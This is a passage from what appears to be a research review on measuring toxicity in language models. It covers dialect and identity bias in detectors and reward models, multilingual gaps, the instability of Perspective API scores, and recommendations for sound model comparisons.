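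The gap between old and new models was larger when sampling was freer. With 25 continuations per prompt at the ordinary sampling setting, RAD at its strongest setting in that test lowered GPT-2 Large's toxic share from 99.1% to 22.6%, but Qwen3's only from 63.7% to 49.2%. SASA more than halved GPT-2's share and lowered Qwen3's by 4 percentage points. In *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that two older methods, self-debiasing and Goodtriever, also did poorly on Vicuna, reducing its fluency to a level they considered unacceptable. On GPT-2 Large, self-debiasing had raised perplexity only from 13.0 to 16.4. Qwen3 and Vicuna are larger than GPT-2 Large but also differ in training data and design, so these failures can't be attributed to size alone.

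## Do the findings hold across dialects, identity groups and languages?

Most of the results so far are averages, usually over text in standard English. A larger model or better training can improve an average without helping people who write in another dialect or language, or who belong to a group that receives a lot of abuse. Larger detectors tend to make fewer mistakes, but not for everyone, and some larger language models show more hidden prejudice than smaller ones.

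### How identity terms and dialect become false signals

A detector learns which words tend to occur in toxic comments. In CivilComments, 28% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. If a detector knew nothing else, such a mention would multiply its odds that a comment is toxic by

$$\frac{0.28/0.72}{0.08/0.92}\approx 4.5$$

Suppose the harmless comment "My gay uncle is a terrible cook" would have a toxicity score of 0.2, or odds of 0.25, without the word "gay". Multiplying the odds by 4.5 for that word raises the score to 0.53, above the usual cut-off. A transformer can learn from context that "gay" is irrelevant here, but only if its training data contain enough harmless uses of the word.

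Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, tested whether size helps. They pretrained BERT models of four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on Common Crawl (a large collection of web pages), on Wikipedia or on both. They then fine-tuned each model to detect toxicity in sentences made from templates and 50 identity terms. For each group *g*, they calculated the false positive rate:

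$$\text{FPR}_g=\frac{\text{FP}_g}{\text{FP}_g+\text{TN}_g}$$

Here FP is the number of harmless sentences about the group that the detector flags, and TN is the number it does not flag. As the models grew, the median false positive rate fell and the rates varied less between groups, whichever text the models were trained on. But the rates for "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" were unusually high at every size.

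Ali and colleagues suggest that these three words appear too often in the toxic sentences used for fine-tuning. But if every identity term filled the same templates, that would be surprising, and the association may come from pretraining instead.

Before fine-tuning, larger models were often more biased. Ali and colleagues had the models complete sentences about each group and scored the most likely words for negative sentiment. The completions tended to become more negative with size and were most negative in models trained on Common Crawl, which often produced words such as "stupid" and "insane". Gender stereotypes about occupations grew slightly with size in the Wikipedia models but apparently shrank in the Common Crawl ones. A larger model can therefore be more biased before fine-tuning and still be a better detector afterwards. These were small models with only 8,000 steps of pretraining,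 so the trends may not hold in modern ones.

Dialect can become a false signal of toxicity in the same way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence on African American English, which has its own grammatical rules, such as "She at the library" for "She is at the library". In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call one of these tweets offensive when told its likely dialect. Some of the bias therefore comes from the labels, and a larger model trained on them can learn it too.

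*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a BERT classifier fine-tuned on Jigsaw's comments, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for Standard American English, a ratio of about 1.9 (Ghimire reports 1.8). For the label "identity hate", the ratio was 8.8. The median tweet in African American English scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets accounts for much of the difference.

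This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of dialect, because the two sets of tweets also differ in content. If one contains more swearing or more real abuse, its average should be higher. Ghimire also used a statistical model to estimate each tweet's dialect. Comparing sentences with the same meaning in both dialects would better separate dialect from content, and researchers have already collected 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations. Scoring these with guard models of several sizes would show whether the gap shrinks as the models get larger.

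Sabadin and colleagues tested guard models on a related problem, harmless text that resembles hate speech. Their English examples included reclaimed slurs and replies that quote hateful remarks to condemn them. Qwen3Guard flagged 41% of this harmless text with 0.6 billion parameters and 26% with 8 billion. The larger model also missed less implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs or swearing (9% compared with 15%). But harmless text was flagged at rates that differed more between model families than between the two Qwen3Guard sizes, with PolyGuard flagging 61% at 7 billion parameters.

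### Equal accuracy with unequal false alarms

A detector can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them differently. Suppose it checks 1,000 comments in each of two dialects, with 100 toxic comments in each set.

| | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 30 of 900 | 65 of 900 |
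| Total mistakes | 70 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| F1 | 63 | 73 |

The detector is more than twice as likely to flag harmless comments when they are in African American English, although its accuracy is the same. Its F1 is even higher on that dialect, because the higher recall outweighs the lower precision. A platform that compared only accuracy or F1 would miss the problem.

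Raising the cut-off for everyone would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more abuse, including abuse aimed at Black users. Setting a separate cut-off for each dialect would require the detector to guess each writer's dialect, which often amounts to guessing their race.

### Overt and covert prejudice

Language models can also be prejudiced without writing anything toxic. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared overt prejudice, which appears when a prompt names African Americans, with covert prejudice, which appears when a prompt contains only their dialect.

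To measure covert prejudice, they put a tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability of each adjective that could follow. If *t*<sub>A</sub> is a tweet in African American English and *t*<sub>S</sub> is its standard English translation, the effect of dialect on an adjective *x* can be written as

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid t_A)}{p(x\mid t_S)}$$

A positive value means that the dialect makes the adjective more likely. Hofmann and colleagues also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because the topics people write about vary with their grammar, and found similar results.

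Architecture made little difference to which adjectives the models associated most strongly with African American English. The top five were the same in GPT-2 (decoder-only), RoBERTa (encoder-only) and T5 (encoder-decoder): "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". When the prompt named African Americans, the top adjectives for RoBERTa and T5 included "passionate", "musical" and "artistic".

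Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted text in African American English better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. They grouped models from different families by size, so differences in training data or design may have contributed to this trend.

To study the effect of training with human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated how favourable each model's top adjectives were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

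| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations improved greatly, while the small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. The gap between overt and covert prejudice therefore widened, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. However, the comparison does not show that feedback made covert prejudice worse. OpenAI also changed other parts of the training between the two models, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement in overt associations.

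Covert prejudice can affect models' decisions. Given only a defendant's statement, models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants described as murderers, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. A toxicity score would not reveal this bias, because the word "convicted" isn't rude.

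### Results by identity group and treatment

*ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) measured how often base models wrote toxic or disrespectful text about different groups. For each model, it calculated the share of groups whose rate might be higher than the model's overall rate. A group counted if the top of its 95% confidence interval was above the overall rate.

Model size had no consistent effect on this share. Between the smallest and largest models, it rose from 79% to 83% in Meta's OPT family but fell from 69% to 67% in GPT-2 and from 65% to 64% in BLOOM. In BlenderBot 3, a family of conversational models, it rose from 58% to 78%. All of that increase came between the 3-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models, which also differ in architecture.

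Differences were sometimes larger when a prompt combined identities. After toxic prompts that mentioned both transgender and homosexual people, 64% of GPT-2 XL's continuations were toxic, compared with 48% for prompts that mentioned men and homosexual people. The first figure comes from only 44 prompts, so its margin of error is about 14 points. The two identity terms in a prompt could also refer to different people. After harmless prompts, the rates for the same two combinations were almost equal, at 8.6% and 8.1%.

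Esiobu and colleagues then tried three treatments: self-debiasing, which lowers the probability of words that suit biased text; written instructions; and an "adversarial trigger", a string of words chosen to steer the model. The table gives results for prompts such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as". "Negative" is the share of continuations that portrayed the person disrespectfully, and "groups" is the share of groups that might fare worse than the overall rate.

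| Treatment | GPT-2 XL, negative | GPT-2 XL, groups | BlenderBot 3 175B, negative | BlenderBot 3 175B, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 66.8% | 29.7% | 79.2% |
| Instructions | 18.4% | 69.0% | 19.5% | 72.1% |
| Self-debiasing | 13.9% | 64.0% | 33.0% | 94.8% |
| Trigger | 20.1% | 61.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

Across all the tests, self-debiasing reduced toxic and negative text in GPT-2 XL by an average of 46%. Instructions worked better in BlenderBot 3, reducing such text by an average of 28%. This fits earlier evidence that larger models respond better to instructions, although the two models were also trained on different kinds of text. The trigger reduced the share of groups affected in GPT-2 XL but made the text slightly more negative overall.

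The 94.8% figure for self-debiasing probably exaggerates the harm. Self-debiasing was slow on BlenderBot 3, so Esiobu and colleagues used only a tenth of the prompts for some tests. Fewer prompts give wider confidence intervals, so more groups count as affected even if the model behaves the same. Contrary to the automatic score, human raters found signs that self-debiasing reduced bias in BlenderBot 3.

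### Dialect in preference tuning

Preference tuning can introduce dialect bias through the reward models that score a language model's answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English (which they call African American Language). On the converted text, the models' average accuracy at picking the better answer was 4 percentage points lower, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

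Greater size didn't remove the dialect gap in InternLM2, the one model family that allows a direct comparison. The reward model with 20 billion parameters was more accurate overall than the one with 1.8 billion (89% compared with 83%), but accuracy fell by about 4 points for both on African American English.

Some of the mistakes concerned safety. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly gave a refusal the higher score. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

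All 17 reward models also scored the original answers higher than the converted ones. When the prompt itself was in African American English, they still favoured answers in standard English. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training rewards a model for high scores and penalises it for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

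where π<sub>0</sub> is the original model, π is the tuned one, *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward for an answer in African American English is lower by δ than for the same answer in standard English, tuning multiplies its relative odds by *e*<sup>−δ/β</sup>. Suppose the original model considers both versions equally likely. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the tuned model would choose the standard version 88% of the time.

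Mire and colleagues did not use these reward models to train new models, so the 88% only illustrates the mechanism. But some of the 17 were themselves language models tuned with DPO. Their reward is the logarithm of the factor by which tuning changed an answer's probability, so a lower reward for the converted answers means that tuning had already made them less likely relative to the standard English ones.

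The results were less clear with human-written text. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of mostly social-media texts without prompts. Six reward models scored the standard English versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American English versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The DPO-tuned Tulu 2 favoured standard English on the converted answers but African American English on the human-written pairs, by about the same margin. The conversion rules may have produced unnatural sentences, but the human-written texts were unlike the answers reward models usually score.

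Aligned models may also respond differently to a user's dialect than to a stated identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B the same tasks with different introductions. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never when the instruction was in African American English or Singlish. Answers to the dialect prompts contained more negative content on sensitive subjects such as politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions themselves, so real users' messages might have a different effect.

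### Toxicity across languages

A model may also be less safe in languages for which developers have less text. Jain and colleagues compared six multilingual models and found that all six had higher average toxicity in the study's low-resource languages than in its high-resource ones. The difference ranged from 10% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 27% for the 3-billion-parameter Bloomz.

| Bloomz model | High-resource languages | Medium-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
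|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.198 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| 7.1 billion | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

In these three models, toxicity was lowest in the medium-resource languages, so it did not rise steadily as resources fell. The largest model in the table had higher average toxicity than the smallest, by 0.006 in high-resource languages and by 0.024 in low-resource ones. Model size may therefore affect toxicity more in languages with less available text.

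Jain and colleagues suspect that small amounts of training text and little safety training explain the high toxicity in Hindi. The test included only languages that Perspective API supports, so its "low-resource" languages don't include any with very little data. Perspective API may also score some languages more harshly than others.

Alignment in English doesn't necessarily carry over to other languages. Jain and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma 7B trained on English-only preference data. The version trained on AI feedback was less toxic in English, but the one trained on human feedback was less toxic in other languages. Teaching an aligned model a new low-resource language can also weaken its refusals, even when the training text contains nothing harmful, according to the survey by Dan and colleagues.

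### Detecting hate in other languages

Larger detectors aren't reliably better in every language. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tests hate-speech detection in four Southeast Asian languages, using examples checked by native speakers. It compares the F1 scores of Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, first with a prompt alone and then after fine-tuning on social-media comments in each language.

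| Language | 3 billion, prompted | 8 billion, prompted | 3 billion, fine-tuned | 8 billion, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 67.4 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 71.2 |
| Tagalog | 62.8 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| Thai | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 76.2 |
| Vietnamese | 74.4 | 72.4 | 78.3 | 79.8 |

With a prompt alone, the larger model did worse than the smaller one in every language, but after fine-tuning it did better in every language. Local training data may therefore be needed before extra parameters help, although the two models also come from different Llama releases. Fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's score in Indonesian and Thai, where the training data had relatively few hateful examples.

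Most of the weaker models did worst in Tagalog, while the strongest, including OpenAI's o3, did worst in Thai. A fine-tuned Gemma model beat o3 in Thai (82.3 to 80.2) and Vietnamese (88.7 to 87.6). But in a companion test in Mandarin, fine-tuning lowered Gemma's score from 77.0 to 65.0. Ng and colleagues suggest that the Mandarin test contained disguised spellings that were rare in the fine-tuning data.

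Sabadin and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3Guard in 11 languages. They used AUC to measure how well each model ranked implicit hate above harmless text that resembles it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. For comparison, they calculated native speakers' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless text.

| Language | AUC, 0.6 billion | AUC, 8 billion | Native speakers | Implicit hate missed, 0.6 billion | Implicit hate missed, 8 billion |
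|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 15% | 9% |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 19% | 9% |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 42% | 19% |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 50% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 72% | 77% |

Average AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.81 across the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi. It barely changed in Arabic and Hindi, where the larger model missed more hate. The larger model also flagged harmless text least often in Hindi, so an evaluator who looked only at false alarms might conclude that Hindi speakers were treated best.

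A multilingual encoder fine-tuned to detect toxicity did better in Hindi. Its AUC of 0.64 is still poor, but the result suggests that suitable training can matter more than size. Qwen3Guard's developers designed it to judge messages to chatbots, so hate speech is outside its main purpose. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that develops detectors of harmful behaviour, although they tested only openly available systems.

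### When annotators disagree

An error rate is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it, and people often disagree about what is toxic. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators who held more racist views tended to rate abuse of Black people as less toxic than other annotators did, and African American English as more toxic. In Sabadin and colleagues' own French test, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless examples as hateful. The guard models scored as well as or better than those native speakers, but mainly because the speakers so often disagreed with the official labels.

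A detector's measured error rate can depend heavily on who labelled the text. Suppose a detector flags 120 of 1,000 tweets, including every tweet that either of two groups of annotators considers toxic. If the first group considers 40 tweets toxic, the false positive rate is 80 out of 960, or 8.3%. If the second considers 100 toxic, the rate is 20 out of 900, or 2.2%. Neither rate is the single correct one, so evaluators should report who labelled the text and how much the results depend on them.

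Disagreement about what counts as toxic can't explain some of the gaps between groups. If two sentences have the same meaning and tone but differ in dialect, a detector should give them similar scores, whatever standard of toxicity it uses. Hofmann and colleagues' matched tweets allow this comparison without anyone deciding which tweets are toxic. Ghimire's ratio is more open to doubt because the tweets in the two dialects had different content.

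Some sentences can't be labeled correctly without information about the speaker. A slur can be a friendly greeting between members of a group and an attack when an outsider uses it. A detector that receives only the words can't distinguish the two uses, however many parameters it has.

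## Can toxicity scores support comparisons between models?

Most of the differences between models described so far come from automatic scorers, usually Perspective API. Every scorer makes mistakes, but mistakes don't always spoil a comparison. Suppose that a share π of a model's texts are truly toxic, and that the scorer flags a share *r* of the toxic texts and a share *f* of the harmless ones. The share it flags overall is

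$$q=r\pi+f(1-\pi)=f+(r-f)\pi$$

If *r* and *f* are the same for two models, and *r* is larger than *f*, the more toxic model always has the higher *q*, although the scorer's mistakes shrink the gap. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error rates differ between the models. This has happened both because the scorer changed between the two tests and because it was less accurate on one model's style.

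### A scorer that changed without notice

In 61 of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, researchers used Perspective API to evaluate language models, and in 29 they used it to filter training data. Jigsaw retrained the service over the years without numbering the versions, and warned users that it couldn't announce every update.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The number of sentences in the highest of the four toxicity bands had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228.

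A change like this can reverse a ranking even if the old and new versions agree about which model is worse. Suppose that two models each write 1,000 texts, and that the two versions would flag these numbers:

| | 2020 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 80 |
| Model B | 150 | 100 |

For example, one team tests model A in 2020 and reports a toxicity rate of 12%, and another tests model B in 2023 and reports 10%. Anyone comparing the two papers would conclude that B is less toxic, even though the 2020 and 2023 versions of the toxicity classifier both flag fewer of A's texts than B's.

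Pozzobon and colleagues found a real case in HELM, a public benchmark whose maintainers add new models over time. Its published results gave a toxic share of 10.7% for OpenAI's text-curie-001 and 10.1% for text-davinci-002. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts, text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1%, but text-curie-001 fell to 9.0% and moved from 35th to 23rd place among 37 models. The update did not strongly affect the least toxic models, so large differences held up better than small ones.

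Retraining the toxicity classifier is less of a problem for the Gopher and Pythia results, because each team scored its own family of models, probably within a short period. It is a serious problem for anyone who copies a baseline from an older paper, and Jain and colleagues advise rerunning the evaluation instead. The prompts need new scores too. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models looked less toxic when evaluators scored the continuations with the new version of the classifier but sorted the prompts by their 2020 scores.

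### Long texts and other languages

Perspective API's length limit also affects comparisons. According to earlier work that Hartmann and colleagues cite, the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation doesn't mention. GPT-3.5-Turbo's continuations in Jain and colleagues' tests were slightly longer than that on average, so the service probably ignored the end of many of them. Longer output could then raise a model's score only up to that limit. The service would also have ignored most of each 400-token prompt.

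Comparisons between languages have a different weakness. Jain and colleagues explain that Perspective API used a separate, simpler network for German and Portuguese, so comparing German with French also means comparing two scorers. ISI's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool* describes an analysis of millions of tweets and thousands of Wikipedia summaries in which German texts consistently scored higher than texts in other languages. The 2023 paper *Toxic Bias* notes that outsiders can only infer such a bias from the scores. A bias against German matters less when the models being compared all write in the same languages.

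### One tool for labels, filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues also describe a circular use of Perspective API. Researchers labelled data with its scores, developers used the scores to filter training text or build detoxification methods, and evaluators graded the resulting models with the same tool. An error in the original labels can therefore look like an improvement when the models are evaluated.

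Suppose that 5% of a model's texts are harmless mentions of gay people, and that the scorer wrongly flags 30% of them. These mentions add 1.5 percentage points to the model's measured toxicity. Removing every such mention from the training data could lower the score by 1.5 points even if the model still produced as many insults.

The filtering experiments by Gehman et al. and Welbl et al. were circular in this way. Human raters also found Welbl et al.'s filtered models less toxic, so circularity can't explain the whole improvement, but it may have exaggerated it. Hartmann et al. acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative and that they haven't measured how much it distorts results.

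Preference tuning may bias comparisons between models in a subtler way. Jain and colleagues suggest that a language model's toxicity judgments may be closer to Perspective API's than a person's are. If so, their English test would have favoured the Gemma model trained on AI feedback over the one trained on human feedback.

### What the archive can preserve

Jigsaw is closing Perspective API at the end of 2026, citing lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason, and offers no help with migration. So that researchers can still study the tool, Hartmann and colleagues used it to score 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and released the results for 5.9 million texts. The archive covers all six main attributes, including toxicity, insult and threat.

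Researchers can use these archived scores to check how closely a new classifier matches Perspective API, or to sort the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts by recent scores. They can't use the archive to score a new model's output. A classifier trained to imitate the archived scores could estimate scores for that output, but it would copy Perspective API's errors and might fail on text unlike that in the 77 datasets.

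The archive contains record numbers and scores but not the texts, so researchers have to find the original datasets, and some social-media posts may have disappeared. Each score is labeled with a date rather than a model version, because Jigsaw never published version numbers.

None of the obvious replacements solves all these problems. Detoxify is open, but its training data comes from Jigsaw and it covers 7 languages instead of 18. Open guard models have fixed parameters, but their results depend on the definition of harm in the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name, although a later team used a dated version.

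### Scoring machine-written text

Developers have mostly trained toxicity detectors on text written by people. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on text from six language models. They asked the models for positive and negative remarks about 34 identity groups, with and without jailbreaks, and labelled the answers by hand. After removing refusals, they had 7,838 texts. The table shows macro-F1 for three of the detectors, including TweetHate, an encoder fine-tuned on tweets.

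| Detector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna, 7 billion | OPT, 6.7 billion | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.885 | 0.715 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.909 | 0.726 | 0.632 |
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.949 | 0.731 | 0.742 |

Detectors generally did better on machine-written text than on human posts, so the usual worry that they can't judge machine writing is too simple. The larger problem is that their accuracy depends on which model wrote the text. Size alone doesn't explain the gap between Vicuna and OPT, which are almost equally large. Some of that gap may come from the labels, because the human annotators agreed much less often about OPT's texts.

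A toxicity classifier can flag two equally hateful models at very different rates if its false alarm rate differs between them. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its non-hateful texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective API wrongly flagged 53.7% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts, compared with 18.5% of GPT-3.5's. If both models wrote hateful text 10% of the time and Perspective API caught 87% of it in each case, it would flag 57% of GPT-4's texts and 25% of GPT-3.5's.

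These prompts invited extreme answers, so the difference in false alarms is probably smaller in ordinary use. Shen and colleagues also describe Perspective API with its definition of an identity attack, which suggests they used the identity attack score instead of the general toxicity score.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study and got broadly similar results, but some figures changed a lot, such as Perspective API's F1 on human posts, which was 0.484 instead of 0.679. They had chosen new cut-offs and couldn't tell whether Jigsaw had updated the model. They found that Perspective API's F1 fell quickly as the cut-off moved away from its best value, while Detoxify's changed little. A comparison at one cut-off may therefore not hold at another.

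### When the judge and the detector share a developer

Becker and colleagues also built a new dataset with nine language models, including three recent ones. It was too large to label by hand, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini label it. On these labels, OpenAI's newer moderation model had the highest F1 (0.891), followed by Perspective API (0.835) and TweetHate (0.824). On the original texts, which had human labels, TweetHate had scored higher than the OpenAI model (0.844 versus 0.838).

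Becker and colleagues think the OpenAI detector did well because its judge was also an OpenAI model. Two models from one developer may share training data or a definition of hate, in which case the detector is marked correct when it repeats the judge's mistakes. The texts also changed between the two tests, so shared bias may not explain the whole improvement. People labelled a sample of 900 of the new texts, and ranking the detectors using those labels would help separate the two explanations.

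The error rate of the judge, GPT-5-mini, also varied by model. It disagreed with people on 36% of the sampled texts from OPT but on none of those from GPT-5-nano or gpt-oss-20b, which mostly refused or wrote harmless text. Such responses are easy to label, but a comparison that relied on this judge would still measure OPT's toxicity less accurately than that of the newer models.

### Toxicity and unsafety

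Replacing Perspective API with a guard model changes what is being measured. Scores from Perspective API and Llama Guard have a correlation of 0.78, so they share about 61% of their variation (0.78 squared). The rest could be random error, but the largest disagreements, over explicit abuse and subtly unsafe text, suggest a real difference in what the two tools measure. Jain and colleagues concluded that toxicity and unsafety are related but distinct.

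Two scorers could rank the same two models in opposite orders and both be correct. A model that swears in otherwise helpful answers could have a higher toxicity score than a less safe model that politely explains how to poison someone.

### Too little toxic text to compare

Older benchmarks that elicited toxic text from GPT-2 often elicit little from current models. Saglam and Kalogerias used only the 1,199 most provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts because toxicity on the others was already low. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* reports no substantial difference in average toxicity scores between open and proprietary models, even with jailbreaks. Becker and colleagues' judge classified none of the text from GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b as hateful, so the test can't rank these models.

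Detecting differences between models requires many more texts when toxic outputs are rare. With a perfect scorer, an evaluator would need about 80 texts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between toxicity rates of 20% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 0.5% and 1% would require about 4,700 texts per model.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose a scorer catches 80% of toxic texts and flags 2% of harmless ones. If 0.5% of one model's texts and 1% of another's are toxic, the scorer would flag 2.4% of the first model's texts and 2.8% of the second's. About five in six of the first model's flagged texts would be harmless. If the scorer flagged 2.5% of the first model's harmless texts instead of 2%, the first model would appear more toxic than the second.

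Harder prompts can restore the differences between models' toxicity scores. Jain and colleagues found that their long prompts drew more toxic text from multilingual models than either a translated version of RealToxicityPrompts or a sample of real chatbot conversations. But the differences disappear again if the prompts are so provocative that nearly every model produces toxic text.

### Do different scorers rank models alike?

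The best argument for automatic scores is that they can rank models correctly even when they misjudge many individual texts. If a scorer's error on each text is random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average over 1,000 texts is about 0.006. The correlation of 0.97 between human and Perspective API scores in Boxin Wang and colleagues' detoxification tests is strong evidence for this view. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paloma Piot and colleagues, which similarly concluded that language models' labels couldn't replace human ones but could still preserve the ranking of the systems under test.

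Defenders also argue that the scores have a clear meaning. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) points out that Jigsaw calibrated them, so that a score can serve as a level of confidence. But Jigsaw did this on data that was half toxic. If a score *s* is correct there, the probability in a collection with a toxic share π is

$$P=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

provided that the toxic and harmless texts are otherwise similar in the two collections. Among comments of which 8% are toxic, a score of 0.7 would mean a probability of only 17%. The formula changes the meaning of a score but not the order of the texts, so it weakens absolute claims more than relative ones.

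Agreement between toxicity scorers is limited evidence that their scores can support comparisons between models. Goyal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between Detoxify and Perspective API on text from Gemma 2 2B, but *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) notes that the two tools were trained on the same data, so they may share mistakes. The correlation was also measured across individual texts from one model with one treatment, so it doesn't show whether the tools would rank models the same way.

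Two scorers can correlate very highly across texts and still disagree about which of two models is more toxic. Suppose that two models write equal numbers of texts. Under scorer A, each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the first model averages 0.02 lower than the second. Scorer B gives the same scores, except that it adds 0.05 to every text from the first model. The scorers have a correlation of about 0.995, but under scorer B the first model averages 0.03 higher than the second. Averaging over more texts doesn't help, because this error is systematic.

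The measured toxicity rate also depends on the scorer. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service gave substantially different rates for the same chatbot conversations. On the otome-game posts that Zhang and colleagues collected, Perspective API detected 58% of the toxic posts on Weibo and 39% on Reddit, while the OpenAI service detected 12% and 6%. The OpenAI service was still slightly more accurate overall, because most posts were harmless and it raised fewer false alarms.

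Using larger language models as judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, two small models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.77 and 0.72, which is useful but far from perfect. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) found that model size was a poor guide to the quality of hate-speech labels, and that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 often did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), language models judging replies to hate speech agreed with one another more than with experts, and their agreement with experts on whether a reply was suitable was close to zero. Agreement between language models is therefore not a substitute for human ratings.

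### What a sound comparison must report

Evaluators should score all the models in one run, and score the prompts again at the same time. For others to check the result, they need to report:

- the scorer's version, or the date of scoring if it has no version number, and whether it truncates long texts;
- the attribute and cut-off, since scores for severe toxicity are mostly close to zero and separate models poorly, as *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) explains;
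- the prompts, sampling settings, number and length of continuations, and treatment of refusals and empty answers;
- the generated texts and their individual scores, so that others can rescore them;
- results from a second scorer with different training data, preferably from a developer that made neither the first scorer nor the models under test;
- the full prompt and settings of any language model used as a judge;
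- human labels for a sample from every model, with information about the raters and how often they disagreed;
- margins of error, and separate results for each language and identity group;
- each model's size, architecture, training data and stage of training.

Benchmarks that add models over time also need a fixed set of control texts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring these texts whenever a model is added, and rescoring every older model's outputs if the control scores have changed.

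The human labels matter most because they reveal whether the scorer's error rates differ between models. An evaluator can then estimate each model's true toxic share by rearranging the first formula:

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

In the example with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this correction changes the misleading rates of 25% and 57% back to 10% for both. It works less well when toxic text is rare. If people check 500 harmless texts and find a false alarm rate of 2%, the standard error of that rate is about 0.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.5-point gap between two models with true toxicity rates of 0.5% and 1%.
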